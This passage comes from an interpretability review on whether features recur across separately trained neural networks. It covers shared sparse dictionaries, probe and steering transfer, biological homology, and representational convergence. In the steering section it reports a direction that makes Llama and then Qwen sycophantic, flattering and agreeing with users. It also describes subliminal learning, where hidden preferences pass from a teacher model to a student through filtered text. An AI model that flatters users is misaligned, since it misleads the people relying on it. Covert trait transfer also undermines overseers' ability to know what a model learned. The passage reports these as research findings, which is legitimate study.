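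The choice of models also matters. Before training, the researchers tested whether a linear map from each candidate's activations to Llama's could identify the matching text among 4,096 options. The map succeeded at least 98% of the time for four candidates but less than 5% of the time for the other five, including versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi, so the researchers left those five out. The overlap of 0.6 therefore applies only to models already known to be easy to align. But failing the test doesn't prove that a model lacks the shared features, because a shared dictionary later worked for a smaller Gemma model.

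### SharedSAE and its controls

That dictionary was the work of Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*. They trained 32,768 latents on four base models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder, and the models vote on which 128 latents should be active:

active latents = Top128(Σₘ zₘ / ‖zₘ‖)

Dividing by the length gives the models equal influence over which latents are selected. Without this step, Gemma had 93% of the influence because its activations are so large. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents alone, so the dictionary also works when only one model is running. Each model's latents must help reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own.

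Measuring agreement after a joint vote would be misleading, because the vote forces all the models to use the same latents. With joint selection, an earlier method called SPARC had a median correlation of 0.94 between the models' activations of the same latent. When each model selected its own latents, the median fell to zero. Ognev and colleagues therefore also compared the methods with each model selecting alone:

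| Dictionary | Variance explained | Median correlation between models | Strongest 50 positions in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 83.1% | 0.43 | 13.5 |
| SharedSAE | 80.3% | 0.79 | 31.5 |
| Universal SAE | 76.0% | 0.00 | 28 |
| SPARC | 61.3% | 0.00 | 0 |

The last column shows how many of the 50 text positions that most strongly activate a latent in one model are also among the top 50 in another. This column excludes the rarest latents, which largely explains why the universal SAE can score well there despite a median correlation of zero. SPARC's models also agreed on their most common latents. For both older methods, the agreement figures come from versions trained less than those in the first column.

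SharedSAE's correlation of 0.79 is slightly higher than the 0.77 that the researchers got by matching two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds. Joint training removes the arbitrary differences between separate SAEs, and the comparison shows how large those differences are. The higher correlation therefore doesn't mean that different models are more alike than a model is to itself.

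Several controls rule out simpler explanations. On a typical token, 59 of the 128 latents selected were the same in all four models, compared with about 3 when the researchers shuffled latents that were active about equally often. On Wikipedia text, which was not in the dictionary's training data, the correlation fell only to 0.72. The angles between latents' directions also agreed across models, though not strongly, with a similarity of 0.31 on a scale where shuffled latents scored zero.

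The Wikipedia test shows that the dictionary works on other English text. Ognev and colleagues also conclude from it that the agreement comes from the models and not from the training text. But, as with the comparison of Pythia and Mamba, measuring how much of the agreement comes from the text alone would require untrained models, and none of these controls uses them.

Very few latents belonged to only one model. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed to, but only 305 of them still did in a sample of 100,000. When the researchers examined the remaining cases without limiting the number of active latents, only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in one model alone, and 21 of these were in Gemma. But a shared dictionary favours shared latents, so this figure isn't a good estimate of how many features the models have in common.

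The researchers also trained the dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and trained a new encoder and decoder to add the fourth. Averaged over the four choices of added model, the dictionary explained 97.9% as much of that model's variance as the model's own SAE did. The added model's latents also correlated with those of the other models as well as they did when all four were trained together. The same procedure worked for an instruction-tuned Llama, for Hunyuan-1.8B, and for Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces most of its standard attention with a different mechanism. This is better evidence of shared features than agreement among the original models, because the existing latents could not change to fit the added model.

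### What transfers between models

Descriptions that are clear in one model transfer well to the others. Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 latents, then scored how clearly each description identified its latent in each of the four models. Descriptions that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 in one model averaged 0.85 across all four. However, only 17% of the shared descriptions reached 0.9 in any model. In another test, the researchers described 90 latents separately for each model, and 88 got the same meaning in all four. They had chosen these latents partly because their activations agreed across models, so the rate for the whole dictionary is probably lower.

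Kim and colleagues tested probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. They trained one probe for each of nine properties, including toxicity, sentiment and whether a text involves mathematics. A score of 1 means a probe ranks every positive example above every negative one, and 0.5 is chance. The probes averaged 0.966 on the four original models and 0.959 on OLMo, without retraining. The weakest result on OLMo was 0.853, for social bias.

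They also reused a tool that describes Qwen2.5-7B's activations in words. They translated OLMo's activations into Qwen's space, and a classifier then used the descriptions to identify which of nine kinds of text OLMo had been given. It was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 95.3% for Qwen's own activations. Nearly all the loss was in sentiment, where the classifier recognised only 6% of the examples. A probe in the common space could still detect sentiment from OLMo's activations, so the information was probably lost in the translation or the description.

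Steering tests whether a latent also has the same effect in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, meaning that it flatters and agrees with the user. They found the shared latents whose directions in Llama were most similar to it, then averaged the same latents' directions in Qwen:

v_Qwen = Σᵢ cᵢ vᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the cosine between the sycophancy direction and latent i's direction in Llama, and vᵢ is latent i's direction in Qwen. The resulting direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way, as the paper's example replies show. No single latent had a cosine above 0.38 with the original direction, so the shared dictionary transferred something that none of its latents represented alone.

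Ognev and colleagues steered all four models with each of 12 latents. When they set a latent to its normal strong activation, the intended concept appeared in an additional 16 to 22% of the generated texts, depending on the model, and the texts stayed about as coherent as before. Doubling the strength raised this to 30 to 42% but made the texts noticeably less coherent. Random latents changed the rate by no more than 4 percentage points. Latents for topics such as geology worked in all four models, while those that detect particular words, such as the names of months, never did.

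A latent's effects agree less well across models than its meaning does. The 30 tokens that a latent promoted most in each of two models had a typical overlap of 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This somewhat understates the agreement because it misses translations, as when a geology latent promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. But a separate measure of whether changing a latent produces the described behaviour also correlated at only 0.37 between models, while the clarity of the descriptions correlated at 0.93. A researcher can therefore be fairly confident that a latent's label describes when it will be active in a new model, but has to test its effects there again.

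If a shared dictionary is frozen, one laboratory can record that latent 8319 detects the word "free", and others can use that label in models added later. The number then works much like the catalogue number of the Jackson Laboratory's ChAT mouse. But latent 8319 in a retrained dictionary could represent something else. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE from three seeds and found almost identical reconstruction, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same latents. Laboratories would therefore have to agree on one published dictionary, and any feature it lacked would have no name until someone extended the dictionary.

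## Is a recurring feature a homologue or a product of convergence?

Biologists call two structures homologous if both descend from the same structure in a common ancestor. *On the hodological criterion for homology* recounts that when Richard Owen defined a homologue in 1843 as the same organ in different animals, biologists explained such sameness by a common type, much as they explained similar structures in minerals. After Darwin, a common ancestor replaced the common type as the explanation. Ray Lankester then coined the word homoplasy for similarity without common ancestry, which implies convergence.

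By this definition, matching features in separately trained networks are convergent. Suppose two language models trained from different seeds both have a feature for negation. Researchers could trace it back through each model's checkpoints, the copies of its weights saved during training. In both runs they would reach a point before the feature existed, and eventually the random weights that training started from. The two models have no common ancestor that had the feature, however closely their versions of it match.

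Biologists rarely have such a complete record, so they rely on indirect criteria. *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons* describes three that Dmitry Sakharov applied to single mollusc neurons in the 1970s: position, special qualities such as the transmitter, and continuity (a series of intermediate forms in related species). Features in separately trained networks can loosely meet the first two, since they often lie at a similar depth and are active on the same inputs, but they can't meet the third.

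In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah compares universality with convergent evolution. Networks repeatedly form the same features, much as dolphins and bats independently evolved echolocation. The popular examples of convergence are abilities, such as flight, but a feature is an internal part, so Olah suggests that a closer comparison would be two organisms independently evolving the same chemical. For whole circuits, it would be the same mutation arising several times. Olah also describes a case that looks like descent. In some of the largest image models, high-low frequency detectors seem to split into more specialised ones, as an ancestral species might. But the larger model doesn't descend from the smaller one, and Olah found no biological comparison that quite fits.

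### Do data, architecture and objective act as a genome?

Two training runs can still share a recipe, meaning the same data, architecture and objective (the quantity that training improves). One could argue that this recipe plays the role of a genome. Two sister mice each grow their own starburst cells from a fertilised egg, using nearly the same genes, and neither mouse's cells descend from the other's. Similarly, each training run builds its own features from random weights, using the same recipe.

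The comparison works fairly well for runs that differ only in their seed. Finding a feature in two such runs is like finding starburst cells in two mice of the same strain, but the match doesn't make the features homologous. The mice inherited their genes from ancestors that already had starburst cells, and some of those genes help to produce this cell type in particular. A training recipe, however, contains no instructions for a curve detector. Engineers copy recipes that worked before, but they select them for the performance of the whole network.

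Experiments also suggest that recurrence doesn't depend on networks sharing an architecture or training data. Mahner and colleagues compared 64 image models trained on the same classification task and found no significant effect of architecture on how widely their dimensions were shared. They also found no significant difference between six models trained on ImageNet and six trained on a larger version of it. Both comparisons were small enough to miss a moderate effect. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. This effect of the objective fits convergence, in which features depend on the problem a network is trained to solve. Sharing an architecture and training data isn't enough for recurrence either, since only about 1.3% of the neurons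 in GPT2-medium passed the test for universality across seeds.

### Networks that do share an ancestor

Some networks are related by descent. A feature found in both a base model and its fine-tuned version can descend from a single feature in the base model. The closely aligned crosscoder directions in Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model are consistent with this. Later checkpoints of a training run also descend from earlier ones, and researchers can check continuity directly by saving as many intermediate checkpoints as they want.

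SAEs that start from the same weights are a less clear case. One example is Gemma Scope, a Google DeepMind collection. Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between its layers, and the shared seed that Paulo and Belrose pointed out probably helped somewhat. Latents with the same index in these SAEs started from the same random direction, which didn't yet represent anything. This common origin makes them more likely to learn the same feature, but it doesn't explain which feature they learn. Ernst Mayr's definition of homology requires the ancestor to have had a corresponding feature, and a random direction doesn't really count as one.

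Gerasimov and colleagues initialized a new SAE with directions that earlier SAEs had learned, so its latents literally descended from theirs.

The distinction affects how researchers should count matches. *Cross-Species Analysis of Single-Cell Transcriptomic Data* warns that closely related species share traits because of their history, so comparisons have to account for how the species are related. Similarly, a feature found in ten fine-tuned versions of one model may have arisen only once. Mahner and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by leaving out whole families of models, and the ranking by universality stayed largely the same (correlation of 0.83).

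### What each kind of likeness allows researchers to predict

Common descent lets researchers predict properties that nobody has examined. If fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, a feature should keep most of the properties it had in the base model, including its behaviour on untested inputs. Such predictions become less reliable as related models or species diverge. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* reports that cell types in mice, marmosets, macaques and humans differ mostly at the finest levels of classification, but also that many of the genes specific to a type in one species are not specific to it in another. Worm neurons kept their transmitters over 45 million years, but many changed their receptors.

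Results on subliminal learning differ on whether models must be related to share hidden properties. Cloud and others trained a student model on text from a teacher model that had a favourite animal. The student acquired the preference even though the researchers had removed all explicit references to the animal. In their theory, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher if both started with the same weights. They found no transfer between independently initialised models. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between base models that differed in initial weights, data order, training text, size and architecture.

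A preference can pass between unrelated models if one learns from the other's outputs, much as bacteria pick up genes from other species. This is a third way for models to come to share a preference, besides descent and independent origin. Models trained on other models' text may therefore have more in common than their separate starting weights would suggest.

Convergence supports narrower predictions than homology, because convergent features need to be alike only in what their shared pressure requires. Someone who knows that bats and dolphins both echolocate can predict that both hear high-pitched sounds, but not that most bats produce their calls in the larynx and dolphins in the nasal passages. Jan gives an example from vision in a LessWrong post. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle, but only some animals arrange these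 neurons in pinwheels, where the preferred angle changes steadily around a central point. Even the shared response to edges may not be entirely convergent, since pigeons, turtles and macaques are all vertebrates and may have inherited it from a common ancestor.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far the pressure of training reaches. They compared the next-token predictions of Pythia models trained from five seeds, using

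convergence = −E[Σₛ p(s) · ln(p(s)/q(s))]

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models give to token s, and E is the average over pairs of models and passages. Models with identical predictions score zero, and lower scores mean more disagreement. If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.5 to each, the score is −0.37.

The models first became more alike as they learned how common each token is. Between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, when they began to use the context, they became much less alike, even though they all kept getting better at prediction. After that the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest hardly did. The models agreed most on common tokens and function words such as "the". On rare tokens, they agreed less than they had before training, when they all gave every token nearly the same probability.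 The study compares outputs, not features, but it shows that networks trained on the same task don't necessarily arrive at similar solutions.

Some things allow broad predictions even though they share no common ancestor. Chemists can say a great deal about a gold atom they have never examined, because the number of protons determines an atom's chemistry. A periodic table of features would need a similar rule that lets researchers predict a feature's other properties once they have identified it, and nobody has found one.

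### Convergence as evidence of usefulness

Convergence may still be better evidence than descent that a feature is useful. The motor cortex atlas takes the conservation of a cell type as a strong sign that the type matters, which is reasonable in biology because mutations have had millions of years to remove it. Fine-tuning, however, is usually short compared with the original training, so a feature can survive it without being useful to the new model. A feature that appears in many runs from different random weights must have formed anew each time, so something in the training setup favours it.

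Comparisons with brains suggest the task is at least part of the reason features recur across networks. Mahner and colleagues found that image models with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting the activity of neurons in macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects (r = 0.74). They were also better at predicting which of three pictures people consider the odd one out (r = 0.76). Within each model, the more widely shared half of the dimensions predicted 42% of these choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. A macaque and an image model have no common ancestor that could have passed on these dimensions. But people build image models for tasks they care about, and all the pictures showed everyday objects, so the result may not apply to other kinds of vision.

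### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known explanation of convergence is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are all approaching the same statistical model of the world. The paper gives three reasons to expect this: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

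They also prove a version of the claim for a simplified world made of separate events. A network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or came from random moments. Its best solution makes the similarity between observations a and b equal to

ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If each occurs 1% of the time and both occur together 0.1% of the time, that is ten times as often as chance would produce, and the first term is ln 10, or about 2.3. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions, so both networks learn the same similarities. In reality a picture can have many captions, and Huh and colleagues point out that no picture fully conveys a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech".

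To test the hypothesis on real models, they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. They then checked whether each picture had the same nearest neighbours as its caption:

overlap = average over all pairs of (shared neighbours / k)

Better language models generally overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. Later papers give k = 10 for this test, so a score of 0.16 means that 1.6 of the ten neighbours were the same on average, compared with about 0.1 of the ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong or weak agreement.

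Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two biases had exaggerated the trend. One is the familiar inflation of CKA in wide layers. The other is that deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best. The researchers shuffled the captions many times, recorded the best score each time, and took a high value τ that shuffled data rarely exceed. The calibrated score is

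(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed score of 0.6 with a τ of 0.5 becomes 0.2. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and language-model performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while that for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models come to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

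Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then questioned the neighbour overlap measure. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When they searched 15 million pictures and captions, the overlap between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision model could now find a car in the same pose, while a language model found a caption about the same make of car. Overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed high in larger collections. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that overlap with vision models no longer increased much in newer, stronger language models.

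Two papers from 2026 address how to compare these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* distinguishes agreement on relations between inputs from agreement on distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. An input's ten nearest neighbours among millions lie much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand, so the larger search is a stricter test, which explains at least part of the fall in agreement. They also found that calibrating the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend in CKA. At a fixed layer, calibrated CKA still rose with the size of the language model, so they consider global convergence an open question.

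Someone can believe in convergence without accepting the Platonic explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models have aligned representations but argues that a "statistical model of reality" isn't the kind of thing they could converge towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests more modestly that models converge on the structure that generates their data, and warns that some of the measured alignment may be spurious.

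The dispute has limited bearing on matching features. Rotating a layer's activations leaves every input's neighbours unchanged, so neighbour overlap, like CKA, can't identify individual features. If the hypothesis is right, researchers have reason to expect many features to recur, but they would still have to find each one.

### Could matches come from the data alone?

Networks might also match because they received the same inputs, whether or not they learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of latents, and the researchers tested how well each description identified the tokens that activated its latent. At the largest size, trained and random networks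 scored about the same. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the SAEs depended on each token having a consistent input vector.

Heap and colleagues offer a possible reason. Suppose that the input x is already a mixture of sparse features z, so that x = Dz. A layer with random weights W then produces

Wx = (WD)z

Suppose an input Dz is a mixture of sparse features z. A random network with weights W turns it into (WD)z, a new mixture of the same features, and a second random network with weights V would produce (VD)z. If an SAE recovered z from each, the two networks' latents would match perfectly, although neither network had learned anything. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but the sparse structure remained after these steps in the researchers' small examples.

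The random networks' latents were simpler, however. Most were active on one token or a few, at every depth, whereas latents in the trained models' later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, the latents that matched almost perfectly were typically those for single tokens. Because random networks have such latents too, these matches are weak evidence that the two models learned the same thing. Matches between latents for broader themes are better evidence, despite their lower correlations.

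Heap and colleagues didn't match latents between networks. A direct test would match SAEs from two different random networks and use the result as the baseline for trained ones. The closest existing results are mixed. In Mahner and colleagues' study, the dimensions of untrained image networks had almost no counterparts in the trained models. But Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. They used ordinary CKA with fewer problems (at most 800) than neurons in a layer, which inflates the score. Their result is still a good reason to include untrained models in every comparison, though it doesn't reliably show how much of the similarity comes from the architecture.

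### One feature, many cells

A retina contains many starburst cells, so biologists can measure how much they vary and how clearly they differ from other cells before looking at another species. A feature usually has only one latent in a dictionary, which leaves nothing to cluster. Researchers have to look for other members of its type in other networks, so the same match both defines the type and serves as the evidence for it.

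Convolutional networks contain many copies of each neuron, which Olah compares to the repeated segments of an animal's body. But the copies have identical weights, so they can't be used to study natural variation. A family of neurons such as curve detectors is closer to a cell type, because its members differ.

Because biologists have evidence besides a neuron's activity, they can also identify neurons that occur only once or twice in an animal, as many worm neurons do.

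### No marker apart from the responses

The most important such evidence is gene expression. A biologist can stain for a gene without knowing what the neuron responds to, then record its responses as a separate test. *Open Frontiers in Neural Cell Type Investigations* cautions that gene activity alone can't always predict what a cell's regulatory genes do. A shared gene also doesn't prove common descent. *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons* gives the example of *Pax6*, a gene associated with light-sensing that is also active in tissues that aren't homologous. Unrelated cell types can come to use the same set of genes, and *Cross-Species Analysis of Single-Cell Transcriptomic Data* warns that sequencing may then fail to distinguish convergence from homology. Still, staining for a gene gives biologists a result that can contradict the one they get from recording a neuron's responses.

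Researchers usually match features across separately trained models by the inputs that activate them, so showing that matched features respond alike mostly repeats the matching. The weights aren't an independent marker, because they produce the responses and each model has its own axes. A neuron's number can serve as a marker between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because neuron 402 in the fine-tuned model started as neuron 402 in the base model. Researchers can therefore pair neurons by number and then test whether they still respond alike. For separately trained models, the closest substitutes are a unit's depth, the point in training at which it appears, and its effect on the output. However, many units share the same depth and timing, and measuring a unit's effect requires a new experiment in each model.
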